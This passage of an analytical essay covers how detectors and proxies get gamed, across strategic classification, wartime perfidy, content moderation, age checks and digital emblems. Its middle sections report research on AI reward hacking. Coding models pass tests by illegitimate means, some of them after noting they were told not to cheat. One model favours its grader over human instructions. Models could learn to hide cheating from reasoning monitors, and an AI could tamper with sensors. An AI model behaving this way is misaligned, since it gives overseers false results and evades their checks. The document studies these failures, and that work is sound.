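Jury can plan for this. Suppose a school wants children from homes with at least 100 books, a place is worth £500 to a family, and a book costs £5. A family will buy up to 99 books to get in, so the school should ask for 199. Families who own 100 or more will buy any more they need to qualify, and families with fewer won't bother. The school then classifies everyone correctly, but families with 100 to 198 books have to buy some they don't want, even though they already owned the 100 the school was looking for.

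Hardt and colleagues show that Jury can efficiently find a nearly optimal classifier when costs have this simple structure. They tested it on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the estimate of the spammers' costs was rough. Gaming is costly to spammers partly because a message meant to spread malware is useless without the link to it. Good features for a detector are therefore ones that its targets can't change without giving up their aim.

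For arbitrary costs, even getting close to the best classifier is computationally intractable under the standard assumption that P does not equal NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that the more modest goal of finding a classifier that no small adjustment would improve is also intractable under a similar assumption.

Operators often respond to gaming by keeping their classifier's features secret. Hardt and colleagues doubt that this is a robust solution, because the features may leak and outsiders can often infer them from the classifier's decisions.

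### Fighters who pose as civilians

In war, being classified as a civilian may save a fighter's life, and civilian clothes are cheap. Adjusting a classifier's threshold therefore can't make clothing a reliable sign of civilian status. The law instead tries to deter fighters from pretending to be civilians.

Article 37 of Additional Protocol I bans killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Perfidy means leading the enemy to believe that the law protects you, or requires you to protect them, while intending to betray that trust. The article's examples include feigning civilian status, surrender or incapacitating wounds. Ruses such as camouflage, decoys and false information are lawful because they don't exploit the enemy's respect for legal protection.

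The ban on perfidy does not cover a fighter who puts on civilian clothes only to escape, because doing so does not kill, injure or capture anyone. The Protocol also says that irregular fighters who carry their arms openly when required are not acting perfidiously. Even where the ban applies, the threat of punishment deters only people who expect to be caught.

Real civilians may be the main victims of perfidy, because soldiers who have been attacked by someone posing as a civilian will be slower to trust the next person they meet. If they respond by asking for more evidence of civilian status, they put the burden on people who may have none and may not know that anyone is watching them. The presumption of civilian status is partly a rule against shifting the burden in this way.

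An autonomous weapon that always holds fire when it detects a white flag would be predictable, so a false surrender would be more likely to work. But with no soldier at risk, the operator can trust doubtful signals that an infantryman might not. Hostile conduct is also harder to disguise than dress, because a fighter who stops attacking also stops being a threat. This is a reason for detectors to rely on what people do, though an act may look harmless until it is too late, as with the man digging beside the road.

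### Innocent people who avoid a flag

People whom a detector might wrongly flag have the same incentive to change their behaviour as the people it is looking for. In 2012, researchers from the Stanford and New York University law schools reported that some people in north-west Pakistan avoided gathering in groups, including tribal councils, because they feared attracting drones. Residents had to guess which gatherings were dangerous and probably gave up some that were not.

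This kind of avoidance can make a detector look more accurate. If peaceful people stop meeting, militants make up a larger share of the remaining meetings, so a strike on a meeting is more likely to hit militants. An evaluator who looked only at how often strikes hit militants would miss the disputes left unsettled because councils had stopped meeting.

Detectors can discourage people from seeking help in the same way. A parent who has read about the two fathers Google reported may decide not to send a doctor a photograph of a child's infection. Someone who expects a chatbot to call the police may stop mentioning suicide. The company would then record fewer signs of distress, which could look like an improvement, even though its users would be just as distressed and harder to help.

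### Over-optimised reward models

People who game a detector usually know or guess what it measures. An AI system can game one without that knowledge, because training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. To train a chatbot, for instance, developers often build a reward model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model rates highly.

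Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how optimising against a proxy goes wrong. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences as proxies, then optimised versions of GPT-3, an early language model, to score well on them. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell.

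One of their methods was to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. Let d measure how far this selection has moved the answers from what the original model would usually write (technically, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The gold score, measured from a starting point of zero, then followed the curve

gold score = d × (α − βd)

where α is the initial benefit of optimising and β is how quickly the benefit disappears. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at zero at d = α/β, beyond which the answers would be worse than with no optimisation. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted what happened with up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, gave a curve of a different shape that also rose and fell.

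Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the target mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and optimisation will keep producing padding. Normally distributed noise can't explain the fall, because the target would have kept rising with the proxy, only more slowly. Larger reward models and more data delayed or softened the decline.

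These models were small by today's standards, and the gold model did not capture any gap between how people rate answers and what they really want. Gao and colleagues did not think their models were capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for more capable models that could.

### The diamond and the camera

A system that acts in the world can get a better score by improving the situation or by changing what the sensors report about it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate this with an AI that protects a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show under each plan. It has been trained on human ratings to predict which videos people like, and it carries out the plan whose predicted video should rate highest. Some plans keep thieves out, while others let someone replace the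 diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. If the videos look the same, people will rate them equally highly.

A care home could face a similar problem if it let an AI manage residents' medication and rewarded it for low pain scores. Treating the pain would lower the scores, but so would sedating residents until their faces and bodies showed few signs of pain.

Christiano and colleagues recommend many independent sensors, but they don't want safety to depend on people adding sensors faster than an AI can find ways around them. They would rather ask the AI what happened. If it can predict what a tampered camera will show, something inside it must represent the tampering, and a second component, the "reporter", might learn to answer questions from that information.

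Two very different reporters could pass the same training. The "direct translator" reports what the AI has worked out about the vault, while the "human simulator" reports what a person would conclude from the video. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares their answers when someone asks whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. Both answer yes if it is, but if it has gone and the video still shows it, the translator answers no and the simulator answers yes. Developers can train a reporter only on cases that people can judge, and the two agree in those cases.

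If labellers sometimes make mistakes, training will even favour the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes. For a system meant to recognise civilians, if the labels record what soldiers believed, the best-scoring model will be one that predicts those beliefs, including the false ones.

*The Pointers Problem*, an essay on AI alignment, explains why it is hard to say what such a system should aim for. People value things in the world, not their observations of them. Someone who wants a stranger to be happy doesn't merely want to see a smile, which might be a grimace. In the essay's main example, an AI shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People rank a world low when its pictures include news reports of mass graves, but they don't notice killings that the pictures leave out, so the AI could conclude that people mind atrocities only when the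 news covers them.

An AI would do better to aim at the things themselves than at proxies for them. But people identify those things using concepts that depend on their own beliefs about the world, and a concept may match nothing real. The essay's example is a person who cares about the happiness of ghosts. An AI that adopts that person's beliefs inherits the person's mistakes, while one that uses a more accurate view of the world may find nothing that corresponds to what the person values.

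Whether a real person is a minor or in distress is presumably a matter of fact, though distress is much harder to check. An invented person in an AI-generated picture has no actual age to verify.

### Reward hacking in 2025 and 2026

Deliberate manipulation of proxies already happens. Reward hacking means scoring highly by a method the designers did not intend. Researchers have studied it most closely in AI systems that write software, which earn rewards when their code passes automated tests. Passing the tests is a proxy for working code.

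*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces results that the evaluator METR published in 2025. The rate of reward hacking was 80% under the original instructions, 80% when the instructions added a request not to cheat, and 95% when they asked for only the methods that the task's designer probably intended. The differences may be due to chance, but the clearer instructions did not solve the problem.

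Newer models have continued to cheat. Cursor, a coding software company, used an AI model to audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a standard benchmark (cited in Rogero). The auditing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as cases where Opus had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up.

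Cheating on this scale makes it hard to measure what a model can do. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*.

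Closing the loopholes removes the reward for cheating, but models may still try. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models unseen problems in an environment where the answers could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to find leaked answers, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that did leak answers, and that it is not a sign of intelligence. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) leans more towards explaining reward hacking as a general result of capable models pursuing proxy goals. It found that leading models, with no training on the tasks, earned high visible rewards while doing worse on hidden safety goals. The two explanations are compatible, since a habit learned in earlier training could carry over to new tasks.

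How often models cheat varies greatly with the model and the test. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. But Rogero reports that METR found the next model in the series, Claude Opus 4.6, tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at another set of tasks. Because the tasks were different, this does not show that the newer model was worse, but a score of zero on one benchmark is weak evidence that a model won't cheat on another. Rogero also finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often, though their methods of cheating have become more sophisticated.

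A detector for cheating can become another proxy. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can scan this reasoning for signs of cheating. If developers also penalise a model in training whenever the scan finds such signs, the model can learn to keep cheating while leaving them out of its reasoning, so the scan would raise fewer alarms.

None of these experiments rewarded a model for reducing distress or obtaining consent, so they are only indirect evidence about those categories. But researchers caught the coding models because they could check separately whether a solution was genuine. A company that rewarded a chatbot for reducing signs of distress would have no comparable way to check whether its users felt better.

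### Would a better grasp of moral concepts help?

Crude proxies cause many of these failures, and AI models now capture far more of the meaning of words such as "consent" than any nudity filter or tick box. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes Delphi, an early attempt to teach a model moral judgement using 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements about everyday situations. Delphi correctly predicted people's judgements of new examples 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as acceptable, and killing one to please a child as wrong.

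But a model can know a concept even if its training didn't reward it for acting on that concept. Rogero describes models that mention in their written reasoning that they were told not to cheat, then cheat anyway. He also cites a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which human instructions conflicted with what the grading program would reward. OpenAI's o3 model favoured the grader, and did so more as training progressed.

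Optimists can reply that developers should also use the model's knowledge in the grader. A model that understands context could label training examples or judge behaviour directly much better than a simple rule could. For example, it could read a father's messages to a paediatrician along with the photograph he sent, and recognise that the picture is medical. Other researchers have used Delphi to steer game-playing agents towards social norms. The experiments by Gao and colleagues also support this approach, since with better reward models it took more optimisation before the true score fell.

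A better judge is still a proxy, and a system that searches for high scores will tend to find its mistakes. If an agent considers 1,000 harmful plans and the judge wrongly approves 7.2% of them, which is Delphi's overall error rate, 72 will get through. Even a judge that wrongly approved one in 1,000 would let one through on average. Delphi's error rate also comes from test examples much like its training data. Optimisation tends to produce unusual cases, and the judge may do worse on those.

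Better understanding should therefore help most where a bad definition or missing context caused the error, and where the system isn't searching hard for a high score. Better understanding can't supply facts that nobody recorded, such as what the man beside the road was putting in the hole.

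## Ways to narrow the gap, and what they cost

Software that lacks the facts can use abstention, which means deciding only the cases it is confident about and passing the rest to someone else. Age checks already do this with a challenge age, which sends everyone who looks close to the limit to a stronger check.

### Abstention and the cases left over

*GLiDE* (2026), a paper on a calibrated decision model, defines the two quantities to balance:

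coverage = cases the software decides / all cases

selective risk = wrong decisions / cases the software decides

Suppose software classifies 1,000 people. Its confidence is at least 95% for 600 of them, and it gets 12 of those wrong. For another 250, its confidence is between 80% and 95%, and it gets 30 wrong. It gets 48 of the remaining 150 wrong. The last two columns of the table add the mistakes human reviewers make on the cases the software passes to them.

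| Confidence needed to decide | Coverage | Selective risk | Total errors if reviewers get 10% wrong | Total errors if reviewers get 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 9.0% | 90 | 90 |
| 80% | 85% | 4.9% | 57 | 72 |
| 95% | 60% | 2.0% | 52 | 92 |

With the weaker reviewers, the strictest setting produces more errors than no abstention at all, even though the software's selective risk is lowest there, at 2%. This is because the reviewers decide 250 cases that the software would have got wrong only 12% of the time. *READY or Not* (2026), on deploying AI agents in companies, points out that an abstention rate doesn't measure what happens to the cases passed on. An operator therefore has to account for the reviewers' error rate and the cost of their time, as *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026)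 does.

Abstention also doesn't prevent mistakes that software makes with high confidence. The outdated record of the school in Minab presumably looked as certain as any other. When software does abstain, some groups are more likely to face the delay, such as 19-year-olds without a driving licence or patients unlike those in the training data.

People may also misread an abstention. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study of clinicians, found that withholding doubtful predictions limited the harm from bad advice but increased false negatives (missed problems). Some clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

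### Whether reviewers catch the machine's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people worked with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI.

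*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which seeing a score did not make people's decisions more accurate. In some conditions, the score widened the racial gap in those decisions because people anchored on the number. The paper also cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online participants, who had no stake in the task and a reason to hurry. The other four all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Three studies did find the bias in experts doing their real work, but their evidence for it was much weaker.

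This is encouraging for a radiologist with time to look at the scan, but less so for a professional with a quota, whose incentives are closer to the volunteers'. Experts can rush too, as did the officer who spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US military academy at West Point with the general public. Participants first identified something themselves, then saw advice that contradicted them. They switched to a wrong answer at a rate of 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. But the experiment covered only errors of commission, where someone follows bad advice. Reviewers also make errors of omission, where they don't look at something because a machine didn't flag it. A moderator who sees only flagged pictures can't catch the ones the software missed.

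Reviewers do best when they have evidence the machine lacked, like the Houston detective who read a father's messages to the paediatrician. They should also do better if they record their own judgement before seeing the score, and if rejecting the machine's answer takes no more effort than accepting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests giving people accurate expectations of a system early on and making them think slowly. Slower review would raise the time needed for the 400 cases passed on at the strictest setting above from about two hours, at 20 seconds each, to 67 hours, at ten minutes each.

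*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also sets out two conditions for meaningful human control, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed in 2018 for autonomous weapons. The system must respond to human reasons, and its behaviour must be traceable to a person who understood it and could have influenced it. If a reviewer approves whatever appears on the screen, neither condition is met, even though the records will show that a human made the decision.

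### Emblems for machines

Protected people and places would be easier for sensors to identify if they carried signs designed for machines to read. A missile's sensors can easily fail to detect a painted red cross, and a vehicle's shape may not show that it is medical, since British army engineers and medics have used nearly identical armoured vehicles. *A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a hospital broadcast its position and a code by radar. An approaching weapon would check both against a database, exchange a short-range radio signal with the building, and turn away. Depending on the range, the exchange could begin up to 30 seconds before impact.

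The proposal creates new ways to cheat. An enemy could jam the signal so that the hospital looks unprotected. An army could also put a transmitter on its own headquarters. Hinck and colleagues think this would be more tempting than painting a false cross, because the signal would stop an attack automatically.

Authentication makes forgery much harder. A trusted authority uses a secret key to sign a statement naming a hospital and its location. Only the holder of that key can produce a valid signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. Copying the statement onto a barracks fails because the barracks is not at the location named, and the authority can revoke a statement that has been misused.

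The ICRC's digital emblem applies the same idea to computer networks. It would mark the servers and data of medical services and the Red Cross and Red Crescent, not people or buildings. D'Cunha and Vignati (2026), in *IHL's lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem*, explain that attackers must be able to check for it unnoticed. According to a draft submitted to the IETF, which develops internet standards, this is because checking must not reveal that someone may be about to attack whatever lacks the emblem. Attackers would not check for the emblem if doing so revealed this.

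The two projects differ on who should issue markers. Hinck and colleagues prefer a central, neutral authority such as the ICRC, which could revoke every emblem used by an offending party. The ICRC wants no central control, as with the painted emblem, so each competent authority can decide when and where to display the marker. Hospitals then don't have to wait for outside permission, but attackers have to trust signatures from the other side.

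Under either design, the signature shows only who vouched for the site, not how it is being used, so a hospital that shelters a mortar crew will still have a valid certificate. Lewis and Ilachinski propose software that spots painted emblems, and for this reason they would have it alert the operator without deciding the legal question.

Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* reports that the ICRC presented a prototype of the digital emblem in July 2026 and expects several more years of testing. Nobody yet knows what the emblem will cost, and some organisations may lack the money or skills to adopt it. Ermert's *DIEM* reports that disagreement over how many kinds of organisation should qualify delayed the start of work on technical standards in 2024.

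Most civilians would have no marker. If commanders came to expect one, an unmarked clinic could be in more danger than before. Hinck and colleagues suggest reversing the scheme for people on the move by putting radio tags on all weapons and treating anyone without a tag as protected. This fits the law, which defines civilians by exclusion, and puts the burden of marking on fighters. But every manufacturer would have to take part, every existing rifle would need a tag, and a fighter could gain protection by tearing the tag off. The enemy could also use the tags to find soldiers, although Hinck and colleagues doubt this would add much to existing methods.

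### Proving an age without giving a birth date

Signatures can also let someone prove to a website that they are old enough to use it without revealing who they are. An issuer, such as a government office or a bank, checks the person's documents once and puts a signed statement on their phone. A website then asks for proof that the holder is over 18, and the phone supplies it. The European Commission published a design for an app of this kind in July 2025.

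A simple version uses a cryptographic hash, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. For a woman of 25, the issuer chooses a random secret number, hashes it 25 times and signs the result. She receives the secret and the signed result. To prove that she is at least 18, her phone hashes the secret seven times and sends the output. The website hashes that 18 more times and gets the signed result, without learning her exact age. A 17-year-old's signed result is only 17 hashes from his secret, so he would have to reverse the hash to pass.

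If a user gave every website the same signed statement, the websites could match their records and track her. An issuer can prevent this by supplying a batch of single-use statements, though it could still recognise its own signatures if a website passed them on. A zero-knowledge proof prevents both, because it proves to the website that her phone holds a valid signed statement without showing the statement.

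Like device settings, the credential doesn't establish who is holding the phone. Adults without a passport, a bank account or a suitable phone can't get the credential and would be left with a face scan or no access. The better the credential works for everyone else, the less reason a website has to maintain an alternative for those adults.

### Classifiers that read the policy

A classifier with fixed features has to be retrained whenever its operational definition changes. A language model can instead apply a written rule, including its exceptions, to each case, so the definition can be changed by editing the rule.

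Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested this on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. On a random sample of 1,000 posts, in which human annotators judged 2.7% to break the rules, the results were:

| | Share of flags that were right | Share of violations found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 with the written policy | 55% | 67% | 0.60 |
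| Bluesky's own moderation system | 100% | 12% | 0.22 |

F1 combines the first two columns into one score, which is high only if both are. Gemini's F1 is nearly three times that of Bluesky's system. Gemini found about 18 of the 27 violations but wrongly flagged about 15 posts, while Bluesky's system found about three and wrongly flagged none. If wrongly removing a post were much worse than missing a violation, Bluesky's system would be the better choice despite its lower F1.

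Adding detailed rules to each label's definition roughly halved the number of posts the models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. Giving the models past decisions as examples worked about as well for the best models but cost far more. Llama Guard, a model trained to detect unsafe content under its own list of harms, scored 0.14, compared with 0.44 for the general model it was built from.

How far people agree on the labels limits what these scores can mean. Two of the researchers labelled every post, and their agreement was 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement fell to 0.27 when two of them judged the posts on which two models had disagreed. When the models disagreed about whether a post was rude or harmless, the researchers preferred the same decision only 40% of the time. Such posts may have no right answer, so a better model might not settle them.

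OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a harder test, in which a model had to apply several policies to the same text and get every label right. The larger of OpenAI's two policy-reading models did so 46.3% of the time, slightly more often than the much bigger GPT-5. OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. Because reading a policy is slow, the company uses smaller classifiers to choose which content to send to its own policy-reading model.

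Rewording a policy can also affect the result, even when its meaning stays the same. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) asked models whether AI agents had behaved safely, then reworded the policy in ways that three annotators had certified as equivalent. For the four small, cheap models tested, of the kind companies typically use for this work, rewording changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond those that changed when the same prompt ran twice. For three of the four, the most disruptive change was moving an exception to the front. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, nearly always in the expected direction, so the models were responding to the policy's content. Rewording caused no extra changes in a larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that this weakness is shrinking.

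In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue that volunteer moderators learn what their community's rules mean by arguing over difficult posts. If a model takes over that work, they argue, the community may lose this knowledge and start rewriting its rules to suit the model, however good the model is.

Missing context is a problem here too. Majumdar and colleagues gave the models each post without the conversation around it.

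### Asking the person, and letting them appeal

The person concerned often knows the missing fact, so it can help to ask them. A carer can ask a resident whether her knee hurts, and a chatbot can ask a child what happened to her arm. Asking works best when the person can answer freely and has nothing to gain by lying. A 15-year-old who wants an account may lie about their age, and someone under threat may say they consent when they don't.

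Appeals let people supply the fact afterwards. Success rates can be very high, as they were for the Colombian police cartoon. KFF, an American health research organisation, found a similar pattern when private Medicare plans refused to approve treatment in advance. In 2023 the plans refused 3.2 million requests in whole or part. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.7% of the refusals, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly. (Some insurers use software in these decisions, but the figures do not separate them out.)

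Appeals reversed just under 10% of all refusals. The error rate is roughly 10% if every unchallenged refusal was right, and over 80% if unchallenged refusals were wrong as often as challenged ones. The true rate is probably somewhere between, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, but so are people with time and a helpful doctor. Some appeals also succeed because of new paperwork, and the first decision may have been reasonable without it. To measure the error rate, an operator has to audit a random sample of decisions, including those nobody disputed.

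An appeal also needs someone with the authority to change the result. Neumann and colleagues argue that AI models should only assist moderators, because a model can't take responsibility for a decision. A company can hire people and still not give them this authority, as Google showed when it kept a father's account closed after the police had cleared him. Appeals also come too late for anyone a weapon has misclassified.

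### The cost of being recorded

Credentials, emblems and appeals all require people to be on record somewhere. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott calls this legibility. Governments that wanted to tax, conscript or help their subjects first had to make them easy to count, so they imposed permanent surnames, standard measures and land registers. Scott objects partly because such simplifications lose local knowledge, and because officials with enough power then force people and land to fit the record. For example, German foresters who counted only timber replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species, which grew well for one generation and poorly in the next.

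Scott also warns about who may use the record later. In 1941, under German occupation, Amsterdam's statistics office produced a map with one dot for every ten Jews. The city's thorough population records made it easier to deport them. Scott adds that the same information could have been used to feed people, so the harm depends on who holds power. But people who register a child today can't know who will hold the register in 30 years.

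These fixes carry security and privacy risks of their own. A database of hospitals meant to help missiles avoid them could also be used to target them. Hinck and colleagues acknowledge that their emblem has huge potential for constant surveillance of soldiers and civilians. An age credential that protects privacy still needs an issuer who knows the holder's birth date.

People without records lose protection too. UNICEF estimated in 2024 that about 150 million children under five had no registered birth. Some will later have to persuade an official that they are 16, with only their face as evidence. Forces in Afghanistan reduced civilian harm partly because they had begun to count it. Visible markings can also protect people as intended. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC told Swissinfo that in 1864 some might have feared that marked ambulances would attract fire, but the opposite happened.

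Each argument is right about a different kind of record. An official or a thief could do little with a signed statement that someone is over 18, kept on that person's own phone, but much more with a central log of every site where they showed it, which the age check doesn't need. Where a register is unavoidable, people missing from it need another way to prove their status. India's Supreme Court took this view in its 2018 ruling on Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system. It allowed the government to use Aadhaar for welfare payments but said that officials must not refuse benefits to people whose fingerprints fail to match.

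### Leaving a category to people

Developers and regulators can also decide not to automate a category. The Amsterdam team halted its family-vlog project, and the European Union ruled out automated emotion recognition at work and school. The case for refusing is strongest when nobody can check the answer afterwards, because the system's owners will never learn how often it is wrong. The slowness of human judgement also protects people by limiting how many can be judged. An officer who has to investigate each suspect can't produce a list of 37,000.

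Defenders of automation reply that people may make worse judgements than machines. Soldiers have mistaken girls with sickles for gunmen, and carers often underestimate pain. Without automation, some work may not get done at all, because no staff could compare every uploaded picture with every known image of abuse. A ban on detecting distress would also stop a chatbot from offering a helpline number to a user who seems distressed.

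These replies are persuasive where the software only searches, or where a false alarm delays someone by a few seconds. They are much weaker where the software would authorise force or permanently close an account, because the fact that people make mistakes doesn't show that a machine makes fewer. The developer should have to provide evidence that it does for the specific category being detected, and that evidence may be impossible to collect for distress or direct participation in hostilities.

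Sometimes a legislature can avoid the category altogether, as Minnesota did when it wrote its law on altered nude images without reference to consent.
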